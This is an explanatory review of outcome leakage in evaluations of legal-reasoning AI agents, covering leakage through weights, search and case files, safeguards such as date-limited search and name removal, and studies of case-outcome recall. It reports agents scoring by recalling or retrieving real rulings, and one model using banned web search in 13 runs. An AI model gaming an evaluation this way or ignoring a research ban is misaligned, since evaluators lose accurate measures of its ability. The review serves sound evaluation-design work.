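# Keeping the Real Outcome from Legal-Reasoning Agents Under Test: Date-Limited Search, Removal of Identifying Details and Instructions Not to Cheat

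## What is outcome leakage, and how can it reach a legal agent?

A legal-reasoning agent is a large language model that works on a legal problem over many steps, such as searching, reading what it finds, storing notes and drafting an answer. Researchers often test these agents on disputes that a court or tribunal has already decided, because the decision gives them an answer to grade against. But the decision is usually public, so an agent can score well by finding or remembering it, without doing any legal reasoning. Outcome leakage occurs when the real result of a test case reaches the agent, by any route, before it answers. Evaluators try to prevent this by limiting search to material from before a chosen date, removing names and other identifying details from the case, and telling the agent not to cheat.

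### Why evaluators use decided disputes

The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent from a standalone model by its planning, memory and use of tools such as case-law databases. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents on US legal research. Its agents could search the web and court opinions, fetch whole pages, query the documents they had stored, and submit a final answer. The best of thirteen models, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged about 12 turns and 29 tool calls per question and got 42.9% of the answers entirely right. Without tools, it got 8.7% entirely right. Removing search to prevent leaks would therefore mean testing a much weaker system than the one lawyers would use.

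Good test questions take a long time to write. Practising attorneys wrote the 413 *Legal Research Bench* questions around novel fact patterns, partly to reduce memorisation. Each question took about four hours of attorney time, for a total of more than 1,600 hours. Benchmarks can instead use decided disputes, which already have answers. SimuCourt, one of the benchmarks Liu and colleagues list, consists of 420 real Chinese judgment documents from criminal, civil and administrative cases.

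Forecasting researchers call this method backtesting. They ask a system to predict, as of some past date, events that have since been settled. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that people put up with the method's problems because the cleaner test, asking about open questions and waiting for the answers, can take months or years. Few developers would wait that long for a ruling on a pending appeal.

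Even without a leak, agreement with the court's result is a weak test of legal reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared model output with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights under three test settings. Always answering "violation" would have matched the court in 77% of cases. The model did no better than that in two settings and got only one more case right in the third, although the quality of its reasoning differed markedly between settings. A leak makes this problem worse because it can raise agreement with the court without improving the reasoning.

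### When a claim leaks

*Halloran Bakery v. Northmere Mutual* is an invented appeal over an insurance claim. A rooftop water tank collapsed and flooded the bakery, causing $412,600 of damage. The policy required notice within 30 days, but the owner was in hospital and gave notice after 47. Northmere refused to pay and won at trial. On 14 March 2024, the appeal court reversed the decision in the bakery's favor. An evaluator gives the case to an agent and asks for the probability that the bakery wins, as of 1 March 2024. This is the reference date, which falls after oral argument and before the ruling. Nothing published after the reference date should reach the agent, but the model's training data runs into 2025 and the agent can use search.

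Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, give a precise condition for a leak. Let K(t) be everything publicly known by date t. For any claim c, let τ(c) be the earliest date at which c belongs to K(t) or follows from it. If t_ref is the reference date, then

c leaks if τ(c) > t_ref.

A claim is dated by when the public could first have known it. Suppose the three appeal judges voted privately on 26 February, before the reference date, but nobody outside the court could know of the vote until 14 March. A claim about the vote would then leak. A conclusion that no one had yet written down is acceptable if it follows from material that was already public. Timeless truths, such as definitions, get a date of minus infinity and never leak. The result of the case always leaks, as does anything that followed from the result. Most other claims need a date check, which Zhang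 and colleagues use to measure how far a prediction rests on leaked claims.

The condition still allows an agent to use most of what a competent lawyer would remember, such as the state's insurance code or a line of older cases on late notice. The agent may not use the fact that the bakery won, or that Northmere paid the claim in June 2024.

The same fact can be proper evidence in one test and a violation in another, depending on the reference date. In a different dispute, set in 2025, the agent ought to find and cite the Halloran ruling as a precedent. For this reason, *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) argues that deleting facts from a model cannot solve the problem. In its legal example, a disability-benefits appeal called *Luther v. Berryhill*, a model was told to use nothing from after 4 June 2018. It listed six pieces of evidence from memory. Three were legitimate: the Social Security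 Act of 1935 and two Supreme Court decisions from 1971 and 1986. The other three were court rulings and a petition dated between late June and October 2018.

The example also shows how much depends on getting the dates right. The model may well have invented the later rulings, since it "recalled" that one federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, had affirmed the denial of benefits, while a version of the test with search turned up a reversal by the Ninth Circuit. The claimant did win. That reversal looks like the answer to the test question, yet it was included in the permitted evidence, dated 1 April. The same version cited a Supreme Court ruling on administrative judges from later in June 2018. That ruling also leaks under the formal condition, but the leak is milder because the ruling is law from after the reference date and doesn't reveal who won.

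### Three routes to the answer

**Through the weights.** Parametric leakage happens when the model learned the result, or something that reveals it, in training. The date to compare with the decision is the model's knowledge cutoff, when the developer says the training data end. Some developers publish more than one such date. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025, the point up to which its knowledge is most extensive, and a "training data cutoff" of July 2025. The later date is safer for judging leakage because even patchy coverage of a month can include an article that reveals the result, though the later date is no guarantee either. Halloran was decided well before both dates, so it is a "seen" case for this model. A case decided after the training data ended would be "unseen".

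Leakage can occur even if the test question was not in the training data. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, trace the leak to what they call bridge data: text written after the reference date and before the cutoff. A law firm's April 2024 newsletter on the Halloran reversal would be enough. An article from that autumn about insurers rewriting their notice clauses could also influence the forecast, though more weakly, without naming the bakery. Zhang and Stadie distinguish leakage from recency, the legitimate advantage of a model whose training covers the period just before the reference date more densely. A model that has read a great deal of 2023 insurance law should do better on Halloran than one whose data stop in 2021.

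Recall of this kind occurs with real appeals. Joyce Hargress appealed against a refusal of disability benefits, and the Eleventh Circuit ruled against her on 27 February 2018. Zhang and colleagues set the reference date at 29 December 2017 and had Qwen3.5-35B estimate, without search, the probability that she would win. Its estimate was 0.00, and all five claims in its reasoning described the court's decision, which it misdated to January. After a checking step removed those claims, the model's new estimate was 0.15.

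**Through search.** Retrieval leakage comes through a search engine, a database or a fetched page. The Halloran agent searches for "late notice hospital insurer appeal", and the case-law database returns the opinion of 14 March. Or it opens a local news story first published in January 2024, to which an editor added the result in April without changing the date. Sometimes the agent doesn't need to open a page, because the search results include short excerpts and headlines, and a headline such as "Appeal court revives bakery's flood claim" can reveal the outcome. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades this kind of exposure for public benchmarks in three levels: search results that reveal only that a benchmark exists, pages that give the context of a question, and pages that contain both question and answer. Decided disputes are more exposed than public benchmarks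 because the court publishes the outcome even if the test is kept private.

**Through the case file.** Input leakage occurs when the description or documents that the evaluator gives the agent reveal the outcome. Suppose the evaluator summarises Halloran from the appeal court's opinion and keeps the phrase "the trial judge overlooked the owner's illness". The agent could infer from this that the insurer lost. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) found that a model given only the outcome-revealing phrases of UK Employment Tribunal decisions, 4% of the features, performed almost as well as models given the full text. In *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), which covers court registries in several countries, the documents sometimes contained the correct label word for word.

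The choice of question can also reveal information about the outcome. Paleka and colleagues compare a backtest to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040, a question that makes sense only if the answer is already yes. Their evidence comes from forecasting, but a milder version of the problem applies to law. An agent that knows an appeal was decided can infer that the parties did not settle.

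### What a leak does to the score

When an agent answers with a probability, evaluators commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, averaged over all cases. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, writes it as

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the forecast for case i, oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of cases. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

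The bakery won, so o = 1. An agent that weighs the precedents and predicts 60% scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. An agent that remembers the ruling and predicts 100% scores 0, and a reader can't tell from the score alone whether it remembered the ruling or reasoned like a brilliant lawyer. The effect is easy to miss over a whole test. If an agent would average 0.20 without leaked results but has the results of 30 out of 100 cases, all of average difficulty, its reported score becomes 0.14, and it looks like a somewhat better agent.

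Even a partial leak can remove most of the error in an agent's forecast. In their paper on temporal leakage, Zhang and Stadie model the reported forecast as (1 − w) times the forecast the agent would have made without the leak, plus w times the true result, where w runs from 0 (no leak) to 1 (full recall). The squared error is then (1 − w)² times what it would have been, so the leak removes a share w(2 − w) of it. For the bakery with w = 0.5, the forecast moves from 60% to 80% and the squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04, a reduction of 75%. With w = 0.3, the forecast is 72% and the reduction is 51%. The model assumes that leaked information points towards the truth, which may not be so for a half-remembered or invented ruling.

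The formula also implies that a leak improves an agent's score most when the honest forecast was furthest off. In Hargress's appeal, recalling the ruling improves the score only slightly, from 0.0225 for the honest forecast of 0.15 to 0. If the agent had honestly given the bakery only a 20% chance, a leak would have removed an error of 0.64. Leaks therefore help an agent most on surprising decisions, where an evaluator would particularly like to see real reasoning.

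### What each safeguard can reach

Date-bounded search is meant to return only material published before the reference date. In the Halloran test, it should block the March opinion and the April newsletter. But it limits only what the agent retrieves, so even a flawless filter doesn't help if the model read the newsletter in training and can answer without searching. Murphy's forecasting tests therefore treat the two problems separately. They use four layers against retrieval leakage: a date filter on the search engine, a second language model that screens the results, date limits on the data tools, and a block on the sites that publish the answers. None of these helps against parametric leakage, so Murphy selects models whose knowledge cutoff falls before the questions.

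PII removal deletes or replaces personally identifiable information such as names, docket numbers and addresses. "Halloran Bakery" becomes "the insured" and "Northmere Mutual" becomes "the insurer". The result stays in the weights and on the web, but the agent has weaker cues for recalling it or searching for it. The rooftop tank, the 47 days and the $412,600 remain. These are indirect identifiers, details that name nobody but help to single out a case. The evaluator also can't delete every proper name, because many are part of the law. *CaseFacts* (2026), a legal fact-checking benchmark, used a name-finding program to check its cleaned claims. The program flagged about 25% of them, mostly for "The United States" or the title of a statute. Only 2.5% contained a name that mattered.

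An anti-cheat instruction is prompt text that forbids the agent to look up the real decision or use its memory of it. Zhang and colleagues used a version that mentions only dates: "Only use information available on or before this date." This covers both recall and search and is easy to add, but the agent can still do either. The instruction is also hard to follow, because to leave the Halloran ruling out of its reasoning, the model must separate it from the older late-notice cases that it is supposed to use, and must date each of them correctly.

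These measures do little to prevent input leakage. A date filter on search doesn't change the case file, the telltale phrase about the trial judge contains no name to remove, and an agent can hardly follow an instruction to ignore the facts it has been told to analyse. The evaluator has to prevent this leakage when preparing the file, for instance by working from the briefs and the trial record instead of the appeal court's opinion.

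## Which safeguards do legal evaluations use today?

Many published evaluations of legal agents avoid outcome leakage by using invented disputes or material too recent for the model to have read in training. Evaluations built on older disputes use some mixture of date limits, name removal and instructions not to cheat, but none documents all three, and few report whether a safeguard worked.

### Invented facts or a real dispute

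If an evaluator invents the facts, there is no court ruling on them for the agent to find. Drozdov and colleagues did this in *Legal Research Bench*. In their public sample question, a Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers, the compressors fail and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The agent must say whether the company can stop paying the finance company that owns the trailers. The agent can still find the Virginia statute and rulings on similar leases.

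*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a larger set of more than 1,200 tasks, which Harvey, a company that builds AI agents for lawyers, derived from real client matters. The paper's example is a fictional $458 million takeover of a software company. The deal documents contain nine planted legal issues, and 57 grading criteria measure how well the agent finds and analyses them.

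When an evaluator invents the facts, there is no court ruling to use as the answer, so lawyers have to supply one. Drozdov and colleagues kept a question only if its answer was objective enough for attorneys to agree on. They acknowledge that this requirement excludes strategy and judgment under uncertainty. It would probably also exclude an appeal like Halloran, on which competent lawyers could have disagreed until the court ruled.

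The lawyers' answers then need protecting too. Drozdov and colleagues published only five of their 413 questions. Harvey released its tasks openly, so it scores models on a separate private set. Artificial Analysis also uses 120 private tasks for its own version of the test (*Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026).

*CourtReasoner* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2025) uses real disputes from 50 US appellate opinions. The agent receives the background, the facts, a legal question and a side to argue, and must write the court's analysis. Because the agent is told which side to take, the main leakage risk is the court's argument and choice of precedents. A court's decision makes grading easy only if the evaluator grades just the result. Here the published opinions saved little grading work, because legal experts still spent 300 hours judging the arguments.

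Evaluators who use public judgments often can't tell whether a model was trained on them. *ChJGBench* (2026), which tests how well models write Chinese judgments, removes duplicate documents but acknowledges that the models' training data may have included the cases or material derived from them.

*Autodata* (2026) suggests a middle way, although its purpose is to produce training data. A model reads a legal document, extracts the principle, and invents new parties and facts to which the same principle applies. From Halloran, it might invent a case about a restaurant owner who reported a fire late because of a stroke. The Halloran ruling would then be a precedent the agent should find, and the grading criteria could draw on the court's holding. The method's weakness is that it assumes the court would treat the new facts the same way.

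Evaluations can also keep real material by using recent cases. The second version of Vals AI's *CaseLaw* has 404 questions about private copies of Canadian decisions made after the models' training cutoffs. The agent is given the decisions and is meant to read the outcomes. The recent dates are intended to keep it from answering from memory. Midpage, a legal research company, includes outcome prediction in its *Agentic benchmark built from real case filings*. In describing its training exercises for agents, Midpage says that it uses cases too new for the training data "to avoid cheating", but it doesn't say this about the benchmark.

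LegalSearchQA, from *L-MARS* (Wang and Yuan, 2025), consists of 50 multiple-choice questions on recent law (2024 to 2026), chosen so that a model has to search for the answer.

micro1's *LegalReasonBench* consists of 50 matters that practising lawyers assembled, with pleadings, court orders and exhibits. In 22 of them the agent may research the law on the web. The other 28 supply the law in the file. At the other extreme from Harvey's fictional deal are the named court cases, such as Hargress's appeal, on which Zhang and colleagues test forecasts. The safeguards differ accordingly:

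| Evaluation | Cases | Search | Date limit | Identifying details | Instruction | Effect measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Research Bench, Drozdov and colleagues | Invented by attorneys | Web and case law | Stated in the question if the law may change | No real parties | Answer as of the stated date | Only the effect of removing all tools |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, Grupen and colleagues | Derived from client matters; fictional example | Client file only | None described | Fictional parties in the example | None described | No |
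| LegalReasonBench, micro1 | Files assembled by lawyers | Web in 22 matters; 28 rely on the file | None described | Treatment not described | No web research on most closed assignments | Yes, violations counted |
| CaseLaw v2, Vals AI | Recent Canadian decisions, kept private | Documents supplied | Decisions made after training cutoffs | Treatment not described | Rely on the supplied documents | Breaches noted, no figures |
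| LegalSearchQA, Wang and Yuan | Questions on recent law | Web search required | None | Not relevant | None described | Only the effect of adding search |
| CourtReasoner, Han and colleagues | US appellate opinions | Web, or a case-law index | In the prompt only | Names kept in the example | Do not cite the source case or later judgments | No direct test |
| Court-case forecasts, Zhang and colleagues | Real court cases | In some versions | Claims checked against the reference date | Names kept in the example | Use only information up to the reference date | Yes |

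### Closing the file or setting a date

Harvey's agents work inside the client file. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) lists six permitted actions: reading a document, searching the file, running code, writing, checking a draft and editing it. Web search is not among them, and because the deal is fictional, the model has no real result to remember.

Closed search protects less when the case is real. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that imitate the questions of US Supreme Court justices in 62 cases argued in the first half of 2024. The agents can search the docket files and look up each justice's voting record, and the real transcript serves as the answer key. Closed search prevents the agents from looking up the transcript, but the underlying model may have already learned it in training.

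A closed file also removes legal research from the test. In LegalReasonBench, all eight models scored 26 to 38 percentage points lower at stating the governing law when they had to find it than when the file supplied it. The open and closed groups contain different matters, so search may not explain the whole gap. Still, a test that closes the file to prevent leaks may overstate how well an agent will perform when it has to do its own research.

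With open search, the evaluator can set a date for the answer. Legal Research Bench adds "Answer as of [date]" to questions where the law may change, but Drozdov and colleagues don't describe a filter that limits the search tools to that date. A missing filter is less risky when the case is invented. Suppose an attorney invents a late-notice problem dated 1 March 2024, and the agent finds the Halloran ruling of 14 March. The agent may then give an answer that was not yet the law on 1 March and lose the mark. In a test on Halloran itself, the same page would give the agent the result. Late material therefore tends to lower scores on invented cases and raise them on real ones.

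CourtReasoner uses real cases and sets its date limit only in the prompt. For a professor's appeal over dismissal from a Nebraska state college, the prompt includes the instruction "Do not cite any judgments rendered after Jul. 12, 2019." The agent could still open the court's opinion, follow its argument and cite only the older cases on which the court relied. The instruction also doesn't prohibit citing later articles about the case. One of the tested systems searched an index of 6.7 million documents taken from the same website as the test opinions, and Han and colleagues don't describe removing those opinions from the index. They acknowledge that leakage through retrieval "cannot be entirely ruled out".

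### Removing names without giving them back

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) is the clearest example of removing names to guard against leakage. It gives models summaries of 500 real appeals and assumes that the models have almost certainly seen the opinions. OpenAI's o1 rewrote each case with new names for people and organisations, but kept the names of states, countries and government agencies. It also had to present both sides' arguments with equal strength and avoid hinting at the ruling, which addresses input leakage as well.

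*DLawBench* (2026) tests how models question and advise a simulated client, who knows only what the client believes happened. The evaluator uses the facts that the court recorded for grading and keeps them hidden from the model acting as lawyer. The Chinese cases use pseudonyms for people and replace a bank's name with "Bank A". The US cases omit the parties' personal names but keep dates and statutory citations, which could still help a model to recognise a case.

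Some legal datasets are anonymised for reasons other than preventing leakage. *LexIssue* (2026), which draws on public Chinese judgments, removed personal information to protect privacy. Hiding people's identities can be enough for privacy but still let a model recognise the case, which a leakage safeguard has to prevent. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) replaced case names and citations to test whether models had memorised the material.

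CourtReasoner's example leaves the names of the professor and the college in the facts, along with page numbers from the published opinion. The instruction against cheating also names the case: "Do not cite anything from McEwen v. Neb. State." If an evaluator had removed the names from the facts, this instruction would reveal them. Combining name removal with an instruction not to cheat would require a more general ban, such as one on looking for any decision in the present dispute. That ban is harder to apply, because an agent that doesn't know the case's name may not recognise the forbidden opinion until it has read some of it.

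An exact date causes a milder version of the same problem. Telling the Halloran agent to ignore everything after 1 March 2024 reveals roughly when the court ruled, and a model could combine this with the rooftop tank and the 47 days to identify the case. The date still has to appear somewhere because the agent needs to know which law to apply.

### What the evaluators measured

micro1 checked whether agents obeyed its ban on web research. Seven of the eight models never broke it. Gemini 3.8 Flash used the web in 13 of its 207 runs on assignments that prohibited research, making 51 web calls. These calls suggest that the ban depended on the instruction, at least in part, and not on disconnecting the tool. micro1 introduced closed matters to separate legal reasoning from research, so the count shows obedience to a research rule and doesn't show whether any agent found a real outcome.

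Agents' reliance on memory is harder to count. When micro1 audited agents' work on the open matters, half of the successful answers it examined cited the legal authority from memory, without retrieving it. A ban on search would not have affected those answers. Vals AI reports a related problem with CaseLaw, where models often relied on general knowledge instead of the supplied documents, even though they were instructed not to.

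Testing models with and without tools gives some indication of how well they can answer from memory alone. In Legal Research Bench, removing tools lowered the share of fully correct answers by an average of 22.5 percentage points, and the best model without tools did worse than the weakest model with them. Memorised law evidently helps little on these questions. The comparison covers models released between February and June 2026. By August, Claude Opus 5 had taken the lead on Drozdov and colleagues' live leaderboard, with 55.3% of its answers fully correct.

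Wang and Yuan's results give less reason to trust recent material as a safeguard. GPT-4o-mini answered 58% of their questions correctly without search and 96% with it. On criminal, drug and state law, it answered seven of eight correctly without search. Wang and Yuan suggest that news coverage of the events behind these questions had probably entered the training data. If so, some questions were about events the training data already covered, although they were chosen to avoid this.

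Han and colleagues tried to make copying less useful by changing the case. Their annotators ranked the facts by importance, deleted one, and asked the agent to reach the court's result by another route. An agent that understood the ruling should need a new argument without a crucial fact but keep most of its reasoning without a trivial one. GPT-4o Deep Research averaged 3.08 out of 4 for the validity of its arguments on the unchanged cases, 2.65 without the most important fact, and 2.69 without the least important one.

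The similar drops are hard to interpret. They could mean that the agent had been relying on the published opinion, which no longer fitted the task. But the annotators also told it to avoid repeating the court's method word for word, which may have made the task harder whichever fact was missing. There were also only 15 examples of each deletion. Comparing the same cases with and without the safeguards would be more informative. *A Benchmark for Long-Horizon Reasoning with Dispute Resolution* also removes individual facts from real disputes, to test how sensitive models are to the evidence.

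Zhang and colleagues measured leakage more directly, by dating the claims behind each forecast. In Hargress's appeal, the version without search recalled the ruling, and a version with search retrieved it. Their full system searched for evidence of when each claim became public and blocked the later court records. On average, leaked claims played a smaller part in the legal cases than in their other forecasting subjects, because most legal predictions relied on precedent and procedural history from years before the decision.

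## How much do models remember of decided cases?

Researchers have rarely measured directly how well models recall the outcomes of decided cases, although many evaluations depend on the answer. In the main test, published in 2024, GPT-4 did somewhat better than guessing when asked how the US Supreme Court had ruled in a named case, but hardly better than guessing for federal appeals court cases. The best recent models recall more case law, but newer studies mostly test recall of a point of law or a state's rule, not of who won.

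### Why models remember some rulings better

Because US federal court decisions carry no copyright and several websites publish them, *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* assumes that models were trained on them. Later judgments are another source, since a judge who cites a case often adds its holding, the point of law it decided, in brackets. A model could therefore learn about the Halloran ruling from an opinion on somebody else's insurance claim.

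Models should remember famous rulings better than routine ones, because a famous ruling is also covered in news reports, textbooks and blog posts, while a routine appeal may appear only on a court's website. Many disputes leave no ruling to remember, since most cases settle or end without a published opinion (*Judge AI*, 2026).

Early experiments for *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* found that models had memorised cases from the European Court of Human Rights, especially widely discussed ones. The paper gives no figures for this. To reduce the problem, the researchers used 30 cases published from April 2025 onwards. GPT-5.4's training data run to the end of August 2025, so they could still include some of these cases. But the model did hardly better than it would have by always answering "violation", so it probably didn't remember most of the results.

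### Asking who won

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts and asked four models about them. One question gave a case's name and citation and asked whether the court had affirmed or reversed the decision below. Dahl and colleagues left out ambiguous results, such as partial reversals. They also left out the district courts, which mostly hear cases for the first time. The models made the following shares of errors when the prompt contained no worked examples:

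| Model | Supreme Court | Federal appeals courts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2 | 53.6% | 49.3% |

Guessing would give an error rate of about 50%. Suppose that GPT-4 knew the result in a share k of cases and guessed in the rest. Its error rate would then be

error rate = (1 − k)/2

which puts k at about 20% for the Supreme Court and 1% for the appeals courts. Knowing 20% of the results would be enough to distort an evaluation. If those cases were of average difficulty, an agent with an honest Brier score of 0.20 would appear to score 0.16.

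The estimate also depends on the prompt. When Dahl and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, GPT-4's error rate on Supreme Court cases rose to 45.2%, which would put k at only about 10%. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so an evaluator who asks once and gets a wrong answer can't conclude that the model has no memory of the case.

Dahl and colleagues also compared errors by court, prominence and age. These comparisons combined the question about a case's result with others, such as who wrote the opinion, so the patterns describe knowledge of cases in general. The models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on district court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, they made fewer errors on prominent ones, measured by a case's position in the network of citations between judgments. For three of the four models, errors fell sharply above roughly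 the 90th percentile of prominence.

The models did best on Supreme Court cases from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest ones. Dahl and colleagues suggest that a model's best knowledge of the law may lag several years behind current law. A ruling from shortly before the training data end may therefore pose less risk than one from a decade earlier, because later judgments and articles have had less time to repeat the newer ruling.

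The models did better on cases from the appeals courts covering New York and California than on cases from those in the middle of the country. They did worst on cases from the District of Columbia Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential appeals court. An evaluator who uses a court's reputation to predict which cases a model will remember could therefore be wrong.

These results are from models released in 2023, and nobody seems to have asked 2026 models about case outcomes on a similar scale. The sample also contained no state-court appeals like Halloran. Qwen3.5-35B recalled the ruling in Hargress's disability appeal, which suggests that routine appeals are no longer safe from recall, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

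There is even less evidence on cases described without names. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) reports a study that found a low risk that models would re-identify people in well-anonymised Swiss court decisions. But a model that can't name the parties might still remember how the dispute ended.

### When the memory is false

Models also invent legal history. Dahl and colleagues asked models for the year in which certain Supreme Court cases had been overruled, though none had been. GPT-4 accepted the false premise 53% of the time, GPT-3.5 82% and PaLM 2 every time. Newer models still hallucinate often about legal cases. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test of invented content in longer conversations, the hallucination rate on these cases was 46.4% for GPT-5.2 and 44.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. Smaller models did worse, with GPT-5-nano at 77.3%. These figures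 don't separate errors about a case's outcome from other errors.

A false memory can make an agent look worse than it is. If the bakery won but the agent "remembers" that Northmere did and gives the bakery no chance, its Brier score on the case is 1, the worst possible. Over a whole test, false memories can offset some of the gain from true ones, so an unremarkable average score is weak evidence that the agent worked without memory.

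### Remembering what a case stands for

Chuck Arvin's *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* tests a different kind of memory, using the 5,314 questions in the test set of CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice dataset drawn from US court opinions. Each question shows a passage that cites another case but hides the bracketed holding that follows the citation. The model must pick the missing holding from five real ones. If a later opinion cited Halloran, for example, the hidden words might be "holding that an owner's hospital stay excused late notice".

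The best of eight models, GPT-4o, scored 0.744 on macro F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines two things for each answer letter: how often the model is right when it picks that letter, and how many of the questions with that answer it gets right. The measure then averages the results across the five letters. Because these opinions are public, Arvin wanted to know whether the score came from memory, and checked in two steps:

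1. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each passage, replacing case names with plausible invented ones and changing the numbers and courts in the citations. If "Smith" became "Wilson", it had to do so throughout. The prompt told it to keep the legal reasoning and basic sentence structure.
2. GPT-4o answered the questions again, using the rewritten passages.

The rewriting changed about 10% of the typical passage. GPT-4o's score fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. Arvin takes this as some evidence, though not conclusive, that the results don't come from memorised case law.

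The test makes it unlikely that GPT-4o depended on case names, but it can't exclude recognition by other means, because most of the passage remains, including its facts and the order of its arguments. The rewriting instructions also applied only to the passage, so the correct holding apparently stayed among the options in its original words. A model that had memorised the sentence could still recognise its ending.

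A changed answer also does not prove that the model no longer recalls the case. Arvin notes that trivial changes to a prompt can alter a model's answers, so some of the 12% that changed may have done so for reasons unrelated to names.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, repeated the test on ten models and added a more revealing version that showed only the case's citation and the five options. A model that does well on this version must know something about the case or infer it from the citation. Demir used 406 questions whose rewritten passages passed an automatic check. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. One of them, pplx-decider, is built to return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

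| Model | Original passage | Invented names and citations | Cited case's citation removed | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 74.4 |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | 90.1 | 89.4 | 87.7 | 71.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.6 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 50.0 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 73.4 | 67.7 | 71.9 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 34.7 |

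Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right holding about three times in four without seeing any of the passage, and GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, about one time in three. Guessing would be right one time in five. Some of the correct answers could come from inference, since a name beginning "United States v." often means a criminal case and may rule out some options. But inference is unlikely to explain the large gap between the models, which all saw the same citations.

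Yet with invented names, the ten models' scores fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points. Demir concludes that the models know much of the case law but don't depend on that knowledge here. The likely reason is that the passage usually contains enough to work out the holding. Memory may matter little in *Multi-Legal-Bench* for the same reason, since the models also read the decisions there. A comparison of older and newer decisions in that benchmark showed no sign of memorisation.

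When an agent has to predict a result, however, remembering the ruling would add a great deal to what it can work out from the facts, because the Halloran file leaves room for competent lawyers to disagree. The small effect of changing names in CaseHOLD therefore can't show that changing them would have little effect on a test of outcomes, or that it would remove the memory.

### Memory of topics, test questions and rules

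Some studies with "memorization" or "contamination" in their titles don't test models on who won. In *Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court Cases*, Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski (2025) had models sort 8,419 decisions by subject, first into 15 broad topics such as civil rights and then into 279 narrower ones. Their best system for the broad topics, based on DeepSeek, was right 82.4% of the time. On the narrower topics it was right 62.0% of the time, about the same as Legal-BERT (62.4%), a smaller model trained on legal text.

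The study by Ortega and colleagues provides no evidence on whether models remember case outcomes, because the models always read all or part of the opinion before choosing a topic. Much of its discussion of memory concerns how much text a model can take in at once. DeepSeek read up to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while Legal-BERT was limited to 512 at a time, so DeepSeek's advantage on the broad topics may simply come from reading more.

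Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested whether models remembered questions from a published set of tax problems. They showed models a question alongside reworded versions and asked which was the original. They conclude that familiarity with the set partly inflates scores. The problems involve calculating, for example, how much tax "Alice" owes for 2015, so the models could have memorised them without remembering any court's decision.

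Remembering legal rules is different from remembering decided cases. In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember* (2026), Doyle and Tucker used the fact that US states answer some legal questions differently. A rule that most states follow should appear often in training data, one that few follow less often, and a hypothetical rule that no state has adopted least often. They tested all three kinds of rule in the law of damages, hearsay (the use of out-of-court statements as evidence) and noncompete agreements, which restrict where employees may work after leaving.

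Each prompt combined one rule with one set of facts and told the model to act as a legal expert answering an exam question. Each area had 8 to 12 sets of facts, written so that changing the rule changed the correct answer. A model that only applied the rule it was given should have done equally well on all three kinds.

The models did best on majority rules and worst on minority rules, with hypothetical rules in between. Lack of exposure can't fully explain this order, because it would have made the models do worst on the hypothetical rules. Doyle and Tucker suggest that a common rule can interfere with a less common one that contradicts it. Suppose most states let an insurer refuse a late claim only if the delay harmed it, while a few let it refuse any late claim. A model told to apply the minority rule might still base its answer on whether the delay did any harm. But there were so few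 sets of facts that some of the difference could come from how hard the particular rules were to apply.

In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), all nine model configurations in the main test scored above 0.70 on exam problems governed by the new version of a statute and below 0.25 on those governed by the old one. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.406 on old-law problems at low reasoning effort but only 0.329 at maximum effort. No court had decided these problems, so the experiment can't show that a model has memorized any outcome. But it raises a problem for tests with a reference date, since a model may apply the law it has learned best instead of the law in force at the time.

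A model can even work out a case's outcome from a rule it remembers. Suppose the Halloran ruling changed the state's law on late notice, and the model learned the new rule from later cases. It could then apply that rule to the bakery's claim and predict the right winner without remembering the bakery.

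## Can the case description itself give away the outcome?

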